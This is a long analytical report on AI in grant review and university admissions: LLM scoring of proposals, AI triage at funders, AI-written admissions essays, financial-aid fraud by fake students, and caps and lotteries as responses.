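AI is a plausible cause, but harder competition may also have led applicants to prepare longer or get more help from their universities, and some with weak projects may have given up. Timing could help separate these causes, but *Times Higher Education* dates the 20% figure to 2018, four years before ChatGPT, so some of the fall may have come before applicants could use it.

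Reviewers may also have become more generous, or some may have quietly used AI. Because AI scores tend to be high and tightly bunched, this could have raised the scores and narrowed their spread. The program could test whether its reviewers have changed by slipping some 2018 proposals into a new round. If those proposals scored higher than they did originally, at least part of the change would be due to the reviewers.

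Even if AI caused the whole change, the scores can't show whether it was gaming or improvement without data on how the funded projects turned out. Either way, applicants were adapting to writing becoming easier rather than to an AI evaluator, because people were responsible for the scores.

### How well AI scores ordinary proposals

A funder needs to know how well an AI evaluator scores ordinary proposals before asking whether applicants can fool it. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had six language models score 2,267 British proposals from 2023. The proposals came from four calls open to any topic, two in the social sciences and two in engineering and the physical sciences. To protect confidentiality, they used fairly small models that could run on a secure computer without internet access.

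The best of them was Gemma 3 27B, a free model from Google. It scored each proposal ten times, with slightly different instructions, and the researchers averaged the scores. They then compared the resulting ranking with those of two groups of experts: the reviewers who assessed individual proposals and the panel members who chose among the shortlisted ones. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

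| Average rank correlation | Reviewers | Panel members |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and the experts' average | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Gemma and one expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

Gemma was slightly worse than a typical reviewer at predicting another reviewer's score, but reviewers weren't good at it either. Given two proposals, the model picked the one with the higher average reviewer score 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

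The panel members agreed with one another far more, but comparing the model with them is less fair. They had seen the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own, so some of their agreement came from shared information. Gemma's input was only the aims and methods sections of each proposal, which included little about the team or the budget. Larger and newer models might well do better.

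Giving a model more of a proposal doesn't always help, though. Thelwall and colleagues describe an earlier test by Sandström and Thelwall on 142 Swedish medical proposals from 1994. Gemma's scores had a correlation of 0.33 with the experts' when it was given only titles and summaries, and 0.24 when it was given everything. The sample is small, but if the result holds, funders may be tempted to give software only the summary. That is also the part applicants can most easily rewrite, as the tests on reworded abstracts showed.

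Gemma's scores were also higher than the reviewers' and much closer together. On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers' scores averaged 4.1 to 4.4, depending on the call, with a standard deviation of 0.8 to 0.9. Gemma's averaged 4.6 to 4.9, with a standard deviation of about 0.3. The model is therefore no use for judging whether a proposal is good enough, and Thelwall and colleagues used it only to rank proposals.

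The scores are so close together that if rewriting raised Gemma's score for an average proposal by 0.3 points, that proposal would rank ahead of about five sixths of the field. Nobody has tested whether rewriting these proposals would raise their scores that much.

Thelwall and colleagues conclude that such models are too weak to replace experts on the final panel, but might help identify the weakest proposals or replace one of several reviewers. The risk of using the software to reject proposals depends mainly on how many it rejects. Suppose the AI's scores and the reviewers' average scores both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.26. If the software rejects the lowest tenth, the funder loses about 4% of the proposals that reviewers would have put in their top tenth, compared with about 32% if it rejects the lower half.

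Other tests have given better results. Stanford Impact Labs applied its system of competing AI analyses to more than 200 past applications and found it as good as generalist reviewers at picking out the projects the lab had eventually funded. Ranking a year's applications cost about $200 and took two days, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round. The comparison should have favored the generalists, because they had helped decide which projects reached the final stage. But AI that searches the literature could also have an advantage, because it might find papers from projects that had since been funded. The lab still has people review every proposal.

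All of these tests used proposals that people had written for human readers, so they measure accuracy before applicants have any reason to adapt. The history of essay-scoring software suggests that accuracy can fall substantially once applicants adapt.

### Pre-screening at the "la Caixa" Foundation

The "la Caixa" Foundation has used AI for triage since 2023, and Carbonell Cortés and colleagues describe how it works. The foundation trained three language models on the full text of past health research proposals and the reviewers' scores. These models are older and smaller than the one behind ChatGPT and only sort proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. In 2023, the bottom class meant an expected score below 5.54 out of 8. The software flags a proposal for rejection only if all three models put it in that class.

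Two people who have served on the foundation's selection committees then read every flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt, the proposal goes to full review like the others. The foundation wants them to be lenient because wrongly rejecting a proposal could lose a valuable project, which is worse than spending a little time reviewing a weak one. The human check also helps the foundation comply with European data protection law, which gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions.

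In 2022, the foundation secretly ran the software alongside its normal review, so it could see how the proposals the software rejected fared in that review. The figures for 2025 come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a summary of a report in *Nature*.

| | 2022 (trial) | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals | 546 | 493 | 714 |
| Flagged by all three models | 116 | 98 | 122 |
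| Rescued by people | 30 | 35 | 46 |
| Rejected without full review | 86 (hypothetically) | 63 | 76 |

One of the 86 proposals that the trial would have rejected went on to win funding. The foundation funds about 30 projects a year, so it would have lost roughly one winner in 30, but its reviewers would have had 16% fewer proposals to review.

The foundation had also mixed in 13 proposals that none of the models had flagged, and told the checkers it had done so. Both people who checked one of these proposals said it should be rejected, but it later won funding. In real use they would never have seen it, so their mistake would have done no harm. But the case suggests that people who expect to see weak proposals may be too ready to find them, and some of the checkers worried about this themselves.

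Both misjudged projects differed a lot from those that usually succeed in the program. This is a weakness of the method. The models rely on statistical similarities to past proposals and have no criteria for good science, so an unusual idea can land in the bottom class just because it is unusual.

Retraining may make this worse. The foundation planned to retrain the models every year, using proposals rejected at triage as examples of bad proposals. These never receive a full review, so if a good proposal is rejected, nothing corrects the error, and the models learn to reject others like it.

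The flags seem to be informative. Of the 65 proposals that people rescued in 2022 and 2023, only one reached the interview stage and none won funding. If they had been as good as the average proposal, three or four should have won. The software also seems cautious. In 2023, only one of the proposals flagged by one or two of the models reached an interview, and it didn't win.

Since 2023, though, the foundation has not reviewed the rejected proposals, so it cannot directly count wrongful rejections. It could measure them by sending a few randomly chosen flagged proposals to full review each year. Technopolis Group, a consultancy, cites evidence from a national program in India that automated screening risks excluding promising proposals before an expert sees them.

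The foundation says it wants to remove proposals with no chance of success, partly because reviewers complained about receiving immature ones. Some of its evaluators doubted that the savings justified the trouble. In 2025, the software and its checkers removed 76 of 714 proposals, or about 11%, leaving 638 for the reviewers. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues were mainly concerned that applicants had no way to appeal.

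They also considered gaming, but only briefly. They note that a nonsensical proposal might get past the software, but it would then fail at peer review and only waste the reviewers' time. The same applies to a weak proposal with better wording. Applicants have little to gain by gaming this system, even if it turns out to be easy, because passing the triage only gets them a reading by experts. The record of the rescued proposals suggests that such a reading does little for someone with a poor project.

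The foundation may soon make its AI screening easier to game. To help applicants understand a rejection, it has been working on charts that show which sections of a proposal lowered its predicted quality. An applicant could use such a chart to improve the work plan, or just to reword it to resemble the plans that won.

### The CRANE call

CRANE, a British cybersecurity research network, went much further in the call mentioned earlier, where AI rejected half of the proposals unread. UKRI's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council funds the network. In June 2026, CRANE invited proposals for projects of up to nine months, with grants of up to £50,000 each and about £580,000 in total.

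In its call document, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking decisions. Applicants could also use AI if they took responsibility for the content.

CRANE gave no reason in the document for using AI, but its timetable suggests that it may have wanted to save time. It planned to announce results six weeks after the deadline, and had already asked applicants to register their topics in advance so that it could review proposals faster. The small size of the grants is another possible reason to use AI. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that funders might, in exceptional cases, let AI alone decide on small grants, where experts' time could cost too much relative to the grant.

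Times Higher Education reported in September that academics had reacted with dismay, and much of the criticism was that no human had looked at the rejected proposals. The call document partly supports this objection. Nobody could be accountable for a review that no reviewer had written, and the panel can't have ranked proposals that never reached it. Applicants who read that AI might help with the initial assessment could reasonably have expected a person to check the result. The call had also invited research on how to avoid relying too much on automated systems and keep "meaningful human control".

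Accuracy is another problem. CRANE's tool may be much better than the small models that Thelwall and colleagues tested, but a tool that rejects half of all proposals has to be very accurate to avoid losing strong ones. The "la Caixa" Foundation rejected 11% to 13% of proposals in its live rounds, after checks by two people. UKRI is testing a more cautious form of triage, in which its own staff can reject proposals at the start, according to its *Improving the funding service*.

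CRANE has promised to reassess all the proposals, Times Higher Education reported on October 5. If the new reviewers don't know what the AI decided, the reassessment could show how many good proposals the AI rejected. Funders rarely get this chance because they don't normally look at rejected proposals again. CRANE would only have to publish the results for both the proposals the AI rejected and the rest.

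### Looking for applicants who gamed the AI

None of these cases contains evidence that an applicant gamed an AI evaluator. People scored the applications in the American and Marie Curie programs. Thelwall and colleagues and Stanford Impact Labs tested their systems on old proposals, whose writers did not have an AI evaluator in mind. Only the applicants to "la Caixa" and CRANE faced one, and neither funder has published an analysis of whether they tried to game it.

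The software at "la Caixa" flagged 20% of proposals in 2023 and 17% in 2025. The share would fall if applicants were learning to get past the software, but a drop of that size could easily be due to chance. The foundation also retrains the models and may change the threshold every year, and applicants may have used AI just to write better. A growing number of proposals that the software rates highly and the reviewers rate poorly would be stronger evidence that applicants are learning to get past it.

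CRANE's applicants had about six weeks between the call and the deadline and knew only that AI might play some part. They couldn't practice on the tool or learn from earlier rounds. Even if the reassessment shows that the AI made many mistakes, that wouldn't prove that applicants gamed it, because it could have misjudged honest proposals too.

In future, deliberate gaming may be hard to tell from ordinary use of AI. The American study found that proposals written with AI resemble recently funded projects, and the "la Caixa" models check for resemblance to proposals that scored well. A researcher who asks a language model to tidy up her draft may therefore improve her chances with such an evaluator without knowing that it exists. Proposals with more unusual ideas, written without AI, may be more likely to end up in the bottom class.

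## Admissions essays and fake applicants

Applicants who used AI seem to have lowered their chances at one American master's program in public policy, whereas grant applicants who write with AI may gain from it without knowing. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) analyzed 7,462 applications sent to this competitive program between 2020 and 2025. People read these essays, so the applicants were adapting to how easy AI makes writing, not to an AI evaluator.

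### Essays written with AI

Each applicant wrote five essays of 250 to 500 words on topics such as their motives and career plans. They also signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help with writing or translation. From 2023, the statement ruled out generative AI as well.

OpenAI released ChatGPT one day before the 2022 deadline, so AI probably wrote almost none of the essays from the first three years. Isley and colleagues ran all the essays through two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, which look for stylistic patterns typical of AI text. They counted an essay as AI-written only if the detector classified it as mainly AI-generated and, for GPTZero, only if it did so with high confidence.

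| Year | Applicants with at least one AI-written essay (GPTZero) | The same (Pangram) | Share of all essays (GPTZero) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 2021 | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| 2022 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| 2023 | 21.8% | 17.4% | 9.0% |
| 2024 | 45.1% | 35.3% | 21.9% |
| 2025 | 56.1% | 45.9% | 29.4% |

The first three rows show that the detectors rarely flag people wrongly. Pangram's estimate of the share of applicants who broke the ban in 2025 is just under half, while the other detector's is over half. Both estimates are probably too low because they exclude essays written partly with AI, which the program also prohibited. Including those essays raises the 2025 estimates to 72% and 63%, but under this looser definition the detectors also flag between 3% and 12% of people who applied before ChatGPT.

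Isley and colleagues couldn't measure how many AI-written essays the detectors missed, because they didn't know who had written each one. The old essays also can't show whether false accusations are still rare, because people who read a lot of AI prose may have started to write like it.

According to GPTZero, 69% of international applicants sent an AI-written essay in 2025, compared with 39% of domestic applicants. The detectors don't seem to have caused this gap, since before ChatGPT they were no more likely to flag international applicants than domestic ones. AI use was about equally common among applicants with high and low verbal test scores.

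### Better prose

To measure quality, the researchers had a language model grade every essay on seven aspects, including grammar, clarity, voice and how well it answered the question. Five admissions officers rated a sample of the essays, and the researchers weighted the seven grades to match the officers' ratings as closely as possible. The weighted score had a correlation of 0.70 with the officers' average rating. The correlation might be lower on new essays, because the researchers chose the weights using those same ratings.

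By this measure, the essays improved sharply after ChatGPT appeared, especially those of international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity. It persisted when Isley and colleagues adjusted for applicants' grades, test scores and other characteristics, so a stronger applicant pool doesn't explain it. The essays also got somewhat better at answering the question and at showing leadership and commitment to public service, but those trends had begun before ChatGPT.

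Some of the improvement could come from bias in the grader, since language models sometimes give higher scores to prose written by language models. This is less likely for the grammar grade, which depended on the number and severity of errors.

Using AI to improve an essay's grammar is gaming if the essay is meant to show how well applicants write without help. But admissions staff who mainly want to learn about applicants' plans may learn more from an essay in clearer English. Isley and colleagues warn, however, that uncritical use of AI can also distort or replace an applicant's ideas.

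### A lower chance of admission

In the 2023 and 2024 rounds, an applicant's chance of admission was 7.7 percentage points lower for each AI-written essay. AI users may have been weaker applicants in other ways, so Isley and colleagues used double machine learning to compare them with similar applicants.

Let D be the number of AI-written essays an applicant sent, Y the decision (1 for admission, 0 for rejection) and X the rest of the application. One model predicts D from X, and another predicts Y from X. The researchers then estimate θ in

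Y − Ŷ(X) = θ[D − D̂(X)] + error,

where Ŷ(X) and D̂(X) are the predictions. If applicants who sent more AI-written essays than predicted also got in less often than predicted, θ is negative. X included about 400 measures, such as grades in particular subjects, work experience and the strength of recommendation letters.

| Adjusted for | Change in chance of admission per AI-written essay |
|---|---|
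| Nothing | −7.7 points |
| The rest of the application | −1.5 points |
| The rest of the application and essay quality | −2.6 points |

AI users sent an average of 2.3 such essays, so their chances were about 3.5 points lower in total, or 6 points lower after adjusting for essay quality. The 3.5-point figure includes any benefit from better writing. The 6-point figure is meant to isolate the penalty for using AI, but it is harder to interpret because an AI user whose essay is only as good as a non-user's may be the weaker writer. Officers may have noticed this in ways the quality measures didn't capture.

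Adjusting for the rest of the application removed about four fifths of the original gap, so a fairly modest unmeasured difference between applicants could explain what remains. For example, applicants who don't much want to attend may be more likely to leave the writing to AI and may also make a weaker case for themselves. The researchers had everything the officers saw, which reduces this risk. But a language model had turned the letters, résumés and transcripts into numbers, which probably lost some of what impressed the officers.

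The comparison group also includes AI users the detector missed. If officers penalized them too, the true penalty is larger than the estimate. But if these applicants edited their essays well enough to look human-written, they may have gained from using AI. The estimate therefore applies only to AI writing that software can recognize.

Pangram's labels gave similar results. When each year was analyzed separately, the penalty was not statistically significant in 2023, when fewer applicants used AI, and was only just significant in 2024. Isley and colleagues didn't analyze the 2025 decisions because the program had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early findings.

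### What the officers noticed

The admissions office did not use detection software, so officers could penalize AI use only if they recognized it themselves. To test whether they could, Isley and colleagues gave the five officers 100 essays from 2023 and 2024, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The AI users and non-users had similar backgrounds. The officers rated each essay's quality and the likelihood that AI had written it, both on six-point scales. One officer finished only 60 essays, which left 460 pairs of ratings.

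When one essay was AI-written and the other human, the officers' ratings correctly distinguished the two about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One officer gave nearly every essay the same rating. GPTZero also flagged 68% of the essays that officers leaned toward calling AI-written, so about a third of the essays they suspected were probably human.

The officers rated essays about 0.11 points lower in quality for each step up the scale of suspicion, or roughly half a point across the whole scale, after adjusting for the language model's grades and the applicant's background. They were particularly harsh on essays they called "very likely" AI, but they used that label only 22 times. At the same level of suspicion, whether AI had actually written the essay made no clear difference to the rating. An honest applicant who writes like a language model may therefore be marked down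 as much as one who used it.

The researchers didn't control what the officers suspected, so this part of the study does not prove that suspicion lowered the ratings. An officer may suspect that AI wrote an essay because they already find it dull. A better test would be to tell officers that randomly chosen essays were AI-written, regardless of who wrote them. Being asked about AI may also have made the officers more alert to it than they normally are at work.

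If readers penalize essays that sound like AI, applicants have a reason to hide their use of AI, which may be easier than giving it up. A university could run a detector on every essay, but applicants could buy the same software to check their essays first, so the detectors' low error rates might not last.

### When AI scores the essays

Virginia Tech announced in 2025 that an AI model would replace one of the two human readers who score each applicant's short essays. If the AI and human scores differ too much, another person reads the essay. As with the GRE, how much an applicant can gain by fooling the software depends on whether its score counts toward the result or only serves as a check on the human score.

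In the master's program's data, officers rated the essays they thought very likely to be AI-written lower than Isley and colleagues' automated grader did, which suggests how the two readers might come to disagree. The gap arose partly because the researchers left those ratings out when they set the grader's weights, to keep the officers' dislike of AI from affecting it. A university that trained its software in the same way and relied on it alone would remove the penalty for AI-written essays but still reward their better grammar. If it also used a human reader, a large disagreement would at least bring in another person, and a gap that widened from year to year could be a sign of gaming, as it could be in Zhejiang.

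### Students who do not exist

California's 116 community colleges admit nearly everyone who applies, so applicants don't need an impressive essay. But some applicants invent or steal an identity, enroll, and disappear once they have collected financial aid. *Fraud Prevention*, from the California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office, describes three stages: a false application, enrollment in classes, and a claim for aid. The fraud grew when classes moved online during the pandemic, since a fake student no longer had to appear in person.

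CalMatters' *California community colleges crack down on fake students stealing financial aid* reports that the colleges' chancellor's office suspected about 20% of applications were fake in 2021, 25% in January 2024 and 34% in spring 2025. *Inside the growing student loan fraud scam* (Blake, 2026) gives a figure of 31.4% for 2024 as a whole.

These figures don't show that fraudsters adapted, or exactly how fast fraud grew. A college system finance official told CalMatters (2025) that colleges had probably become better at detecting fraud, which would raise the numbers. *'It's appalling': Feds ramp up investigations of 'ghost student' fraud* (ABC News, 2026) reports an FBI national count of 830,000 fraudulent student aid accounts and more than $130 million stolen. That count has the same limits, but it does suggest that fraudsters depend on volume, because the average is only about $160 per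 account, although a single stolen identity can support a loan application for $10,000.

### Filters and identity checks

Since 2022, California's community colleges have added software that detects false applications, defenses against automated ones, and a system for sharing suspicious cases. In early 2024, they introduced identity checks by the company ID.me. The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office says this halved the number of confirmed fraudulent applications within two weeks, but that was too soon to tell whether fraudsters would find a way around the checks. The checks were also optional for most applicants, and the share of applications suspected of being fraudulent was higher a year later.

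The colleges then turned to machine learning. Most now use Lightleap, which gives each applicant a risk score based on clues such as their device, their location and whether their phone number appears in an application to another college. Its first users, two colleges near San Jose, found that it caught twice as many suspected fraudsters as their previous system, according to LAist's *How California community colleges are using AI to battle financial aid fraud*. One college president estimated that it had eliminated 96% of the fraud at her college, though she couldn't count undetected fake students.

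Reported losses have fallen since most colleges adopted such software. They were about $6.5 million in the first three months of 2025 and $1.9 million in the same months of 2026, according to CalMatters and Local News Matters' *Community colleges use AI to fight fraudsters* (2026). The 2026 figure may rise, because colleges can take months to discover a theft. Sacramento-area colleges suspected that 64% of their applications were fake in early 2025 and 12% a year later. The state had improved its own filter by then, so it may have stopped more of the fakes before they reached the colleges.

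The colleges' governing board voted in May 2025 to require identity checks for everyone, but by the following May only about half of students were completing one. *Implementation of Required Digital Identity Verification* (Ferguson, Hadsell and Hayward, 2026) set August 11, 2026 as the date when colleges would stop receiving applications without an identity check. Applicants can use ID.me, a digital driver's license or an in-person check. For some, including minors, the system can instead use data from schools and other trusted organizations.

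The US Department of Education also tightened its rules in 2025, telling colleges to check some students' identity documents, at least by video call. In April 2026, it began screening aid applications itself. The department says its identity policy prevented more than $171 million in fraud in California. A state official told CalMatters that most of the colleges were already making such checks, and the head of the company behind Lightleap said the $171 million figure had no basis. He estimates that Lightleap prevented $34 million, though he has a commercial interest in the product.

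*California Community Colleges Consider New Application Fee to Deter Scammers* (Cai, 2025) reports that the board also considered an application fee of up to $10. In the theory's terms, a fee raises the manipulation cost. But if a fake account brings in about $160 on average, a $10 fee would deter only the least successful fraudsters, and real students would have to pay it too. The colleges dropped the idea once fraud began to fall.

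### What the fraudsters changed

The best evidence of adaptation comes from college officials who saw what happened after a particular check or exemption.

| Check or exemption | What fraudsters did |
|---|---|
| Staff looked for invented addresses | Used real ones |
| Los Angeles colleges let homeless students apply without an address | Sent thousands of applications claiming to be homeless |
| ID.me accepted only adults | Posed as minors |
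| New applicants had to get past the filters | Took over former students' accounts |
| Staff compared faces with identity documents on Zoom | Used software to put another face over their own |
| Teachers checked whether students took part | Completed one or two courses, then enrolled full-time and left with the aid |

The Los Angeles case is the clearest example of adaptation, because the false claims arrived soon after the colleges relaxed the rule. In several other cases, officials described a trick that gets around a check but didn't show that it became more common after the check began, so fraudsters may already have been using some of these tricks.

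The California Community Colleges Chancellor's Office's *Fraud FAQ* describes "fraud scouts", who enroll without asking for financial aid and collect class materials that help later fake students pass as real. Perhaps for this reason, Ferguson and colleagues gave only general guidance in their public memo and sent the technical details to colleges privately.

It is too early to say how fraudsters have responded to the identity requirement. O'Connor and McWhinney (2026) report in *Enrollment ‘Fraud Ring’ Forces Some Grossmont-Cuyamaca Online Classes to In-Person Instruction* that a college district near San Diego moved some online classes to in-person teaching in November 2026 because of a suspected fraud ring. This suggests the requirement hasn't ended the problem, but the ring could have used stolen identities or accounts from before August.

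### Real students caught in between

None of the fraud figures includes real students whom the checks blocked. When the first two colleges used Lightleap to drop about 1,000 suspected fraudsters, nobody complained of a mistake. This is encouraging, but a real student who was blocked might have given up or gone elsewhere instead of complaining. The California State Auditor's *California Community Colleges* includes in its audit scope whether the checks could deny admission to legitimate students and how those students can prove who they are.

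As with screens for rigged contracts, false alarms make up a larger share of flags when fraud is rare, so reducing fraud makes each flag less reliable. If a screen catches 90% of fake applicants and wrongly flags 2% of real ones, the share of flagged applicants who are real rises from about 4% when 34% of all applicants are fake to about 30% when 5% are fake.

Checks for fake applicants can also delay aid. In 2026, new federal screening delayed student aid information to some California State University campuses by five to six weeks, according to LAist's *Some Cal State students got financial aid decisions a lot later*. About 23,000 returning students at one campus learned their aid amounts in August instead of May or June. The delay didn't affect students who had applied for aid by March 2, and the campus postponed its payment deadline.

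Not screening applicants would also keep real students out. A chancellor in San Jose told ABC7 News, in *'Ghost students' stealing millions in financial aid from CA community colleges*, that a class with 50 seats might have only six real students and more than 100 people on the waiting list. A screen that removed the other 44 but wrongly blocked a few real students would still let in far more real students than it kept out.

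### What an identity check can establish

An identity check works against invented students because it compares an applicant's claim with a record that someone else made earlier, such as a driver's license. A fraudster can easily generate a thousand names but can't get a license for each one. The check therefore makes every additional fake application harder to submit, which matters a lot to fraudsters who depend on submitting many. Most real students can complete it in a few minutes, though it can be much harder for those without documents or a suitable phone.

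It is weaker against a stolen identity, because the record is real and the fraudster only has to pass as its owner. It does nothing against people who enroll under their own names for a share of the money, a tactic the chancellor's office also describes. To catch them, colleges have to check whether a student is studying, and some fraudsters already complete a course or two to pass that check. The check still slows them down, because each theft then takes a semester.

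An applicant who asks ChatGPT for an essay would pass every identity check, because she is who she says she is. The university doesn't know how much of the writing is hers, and usually no outside record can settle that. The closest thing to one is a sample of her writing from a supervised exam. A large gap between that sample and her essay would still prove little, since people write better with time and honest advice, and some memorize templates for the exam.

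The two kinds of mistake also differ in how easily an institution can correct them. A real student whom the software takes for a fake can prove her identity by bringing her passport to campus. But an honest writer whom an admissions officer suspects of using AI may never learn why she was rejected, and even if she did, she would have little evidence that she wrote the essay herself.

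## Caps, lotteries and unannounced checks

A university often can't tell how much of an essay is the applicant's own work, and funders have the same problem with proposals. An institution can make less depend on an application's score instead of trying to perfect the score. It can limit how often people apply, draw lots among proposals of similar merit, rely less on long written texts, or check people without warning.

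### A limit on applications

The NIH now accepts at most six applications a year from each lead investigator. According to the notice reproduced by FR Tracker, the cap covers new proposals, renewals, resubmissions and revisions, but not training or conference grants. UIC's *NIH to Limit AI Use, Cap P.I. Grant Applications* reports that the NIH set the cap because some investigators had been submitting large numbers of applications.

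Under a cap of six proposals, anyone who wants to submit a seventh has to give up one of the other six. AI can reduce the work of writing a proposal, but it can't free up another slot. The cap doesn't affect people who submit six or fewer, however. Suppose 50 out of 10,000 investigators submit 20 proposals each and the rest submit one. The cap removes 700 of the 10,950 proposals, or about 6%. If AI then leads everyone else to submit an average of 1.2, the total rises to about 12,240, more than before the cap.

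Something like this may have happened at the NIH, which expected its cap to affect relatively few people. Application numbers have broken records since the cap took effect. According to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026), the agency reviewed a record 33,640 applications for its May 2026 round. By September it had more than 35,000 for the January 2027 round, with small-business proposals still to come. The numbers might have been even higher without the cap, and a government shutdown in late 2025 may have pushed some applications into later rounds.

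To cope, NIH panels now discuss only 30% to 35% of applications in most meetings, instead of about half. Applications in the middle third can still win funding through written reviews and a vote, but without a discussion in which one reviewer might point out a flaw the others missed.

The main objection to a cap is that it treats a researcher with seven good ideas the same as one with seven bad ones. The usual reply is that researchers know which of their ideas are best and will drop the weakest. Researchers may also find ways around the limit. Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026) explains that only applications on which someone is a lead investigator count. A large laboratory could therefore have different members lead its proposals.

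Some funders cap the number of applications per university rather than per person. One recent UKRI call let each institution lead only one application. Salmon notes that this moves the work of choosing to the universities, which may be less experienced at it. The total work can still fall if their internal reviews are simpler than the funder's.

### The ERC's longer ban

The ERC limits reapplications based on how well an applicant did last time. In the first stage of most of its competitions, weaker proposals get a B, which bars the applicant from the next annual call, or a C, which bars them from the next two.

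This discourages people from submitting proposals that aren't ready, however little effort they take to write. Suppose a researcher has a 5% chance of winning this year, or 12% next year if she takes time to improve her proposal. If she can apply both times, her overall chance is about 16%. If failing this year would keep her out next year, she should wait.

In April 2026, the ERC announced that it would extend each ban by a year. Leptin (2026) wrote in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding* that the old system had worked when each panel had 50 to 150 proposals, but that some panels now had more than 250. Asking researchers to hold back from applying had not helped much, and the ERC couldn't keep making its panels bigger.

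Researchers protested in an open letter, partly because they feared the plan would "discourage bold ideas", according to Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026). An unusual proposal may be more likely to divide reviewers, and an unlucky grade does more harm when the ban is longer. The change would also have applied to people the ERC had already rejected, who couldn't have taken it into account when they decided to apply. When she announced the plan, Leptin wrote that the ERC had found no less painful way to reduce the workload.

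Thirteen days later, the ERC dropped the plan for its main individual grants. The council kept a wider ban only for Synergy Grants, which go to groups of researchers. A low grade in the ERC's main individual competitions now also keeps an applicant out of the Synergy call (Leptin, 2026, *ERC Scientific Council readjusts rules for reapplication*). Because the ERC never introduced the longer ban for individual grants, nobody knows whether it would have prevented any of the 60% rise in Starting Grant proposals described earlier.

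### What a lottery does to the cutoff

A tiny difference in score can affect a researcher's funding for years. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, describe a Dutch study of early-career researchers who scored just above or just below a funding cutoff. Over the next eight years, those just above it received more than twice as much further funding as those just below, partly because the latter applied less often.

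In a partial lottery, a funder accepts the best proposals, rejects the worst and draws lots among the rest. Suppose it has 100 proposals and 20 grants. Without a lottery, moving from 21st place to 20th raises a proposal's chance of funding from zero to 100%. If the funder instead accepts the top 10 and draws lots among the next 20 for the remaining grants, both places have a 50% chance, so an applicant gains nothing from that move. But moving from 31st place to 30th now raises the chance from zero to 50%, and moving from 11th to 10th raises it from 50% to 100%.

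Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, measured these jumps using reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss National Science Foundation. Under existing lottery designs, changing one review by one point could change an applicant's chance by more than 30 percentage points. In the design they propose, as in the theoretical lottery described earlier, the chance of selection rises steadily with the score:

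p = min{1, max{0, wu + b}},

where u is a proposal's score from 0 to 1, w determines how quickly the chance rises, and b makes the chances add up to the number of grants. For example, with two grants, four proposals and w = 2, a small improvement to one proposal has these effects:

| Score | Chance | Chance if C's score rises to 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0.2 | 0% | 0% |
| B: 0.4 | 20% | 15% |
| C: 0.7 | 80% | 85% |
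| D: 0.9 | 100% | 100% |

C gains only 5 percentage points. The drawback is that the funder sometimes picks B over C, although C has a much higher score. Even a 5-point gain is also worth having if a language model can raise a score by 0.05 for almost nothing. Goldberg and colleagues tested their design by changing scores in existing data, so the test can't show how applicants would respond.

### How applicants responded to lotteries

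The Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery for its Explorer Grants since 2013. Three panel members vote on whether each proposal is viable and could transform its field, and proposals with at least two votes enter the draw. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of applicants. Of the 126 who replied, 75% said the lottery had made no difference to how long they spent on their application. Only 16% said they had spent less time, which was one of the hoped-for benefits of letting luck play a larger part.

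This makes sense given the odds. Between 2013 and 2019, panels let only 86 of 394 applications (22%) into the draw, and 56 of those (65%) won, so persuading the panel was still the hard part. The survey relied on people's memories, though, and only 39% of those invited replied.

A lottery need not reduce effort, even in theory. In *Optimal Large-Contest Design* (2026), total effort is highest when everyone above a threshold has a chance at a randomly awarded prize, provided the organizer can observe effort perfectly. That effort benefits a funder if applicants put it into their research plans rather than their wording. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), which proposes another lottery design, raises the possibility that applicants would work harder or propose riskier projects, but leaves the question to future research.

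The clearest response to lotteries so far is that more people apply. After the British Academy introduced one for its Small Research Grants in 2022, applications rose from about 600 to more than 1,100 in the most recent round, according to its *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). Unless the number of grants also rose, the average applicant's chance of receiving one fell by almost half.

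AI could explain some of that increase, since ChatGPT appeared the same year. But Thomas, Barnett and Emond (2025), in *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, compared the small grants with two of the academy's fellowships and estimated that the lottery brought in about 500 extra applicants a year. This comparison removes the effect of AI only if AI affected all three programs equally, and AI may help more with applications for small grants than for fellowships.

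The academy has extended the lottery to 2028, partly because its applicants and winners became more diverse. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage received 17% of awards, up from 11%. About 60% of applicants now pass the quality check and enter the draw, a much larger share than in New Zealand, so most gain little from polishing their applications further.

### Drawing lots before anyone writes a proposal

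A German foundation that funds innovation in higher education holds its lottery before reviewing proposals. In 2024, it received 6,033 expressions of interest, each at most 1,500 characters long, and drew 500 from those that were eligible. Only the applicants drawn could submit a full proposal. Reviewers assessed 461 proposals, and the foundation funded 152.

Good writing can't improve an applicant's chances in such a draw. In *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025) estimate that the process cost €4.2 million in working time, 68% less than the €13.1 million that an ordinary competition would have cost. The second figure depends on what applicants said they would have done without a lottery, and people who expect to lose a draw may overstate how readily they would have written a full proposal.

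The foundation turned away more than 90% of eligible applicants without judging their ideas, presumably including most of the best ones. Only about a quarter of applicants thought this approach would lead to better projects than a conventional one. In the approach's defense, reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, and most of the work in an ordinary competition goes into proposals that don't win.

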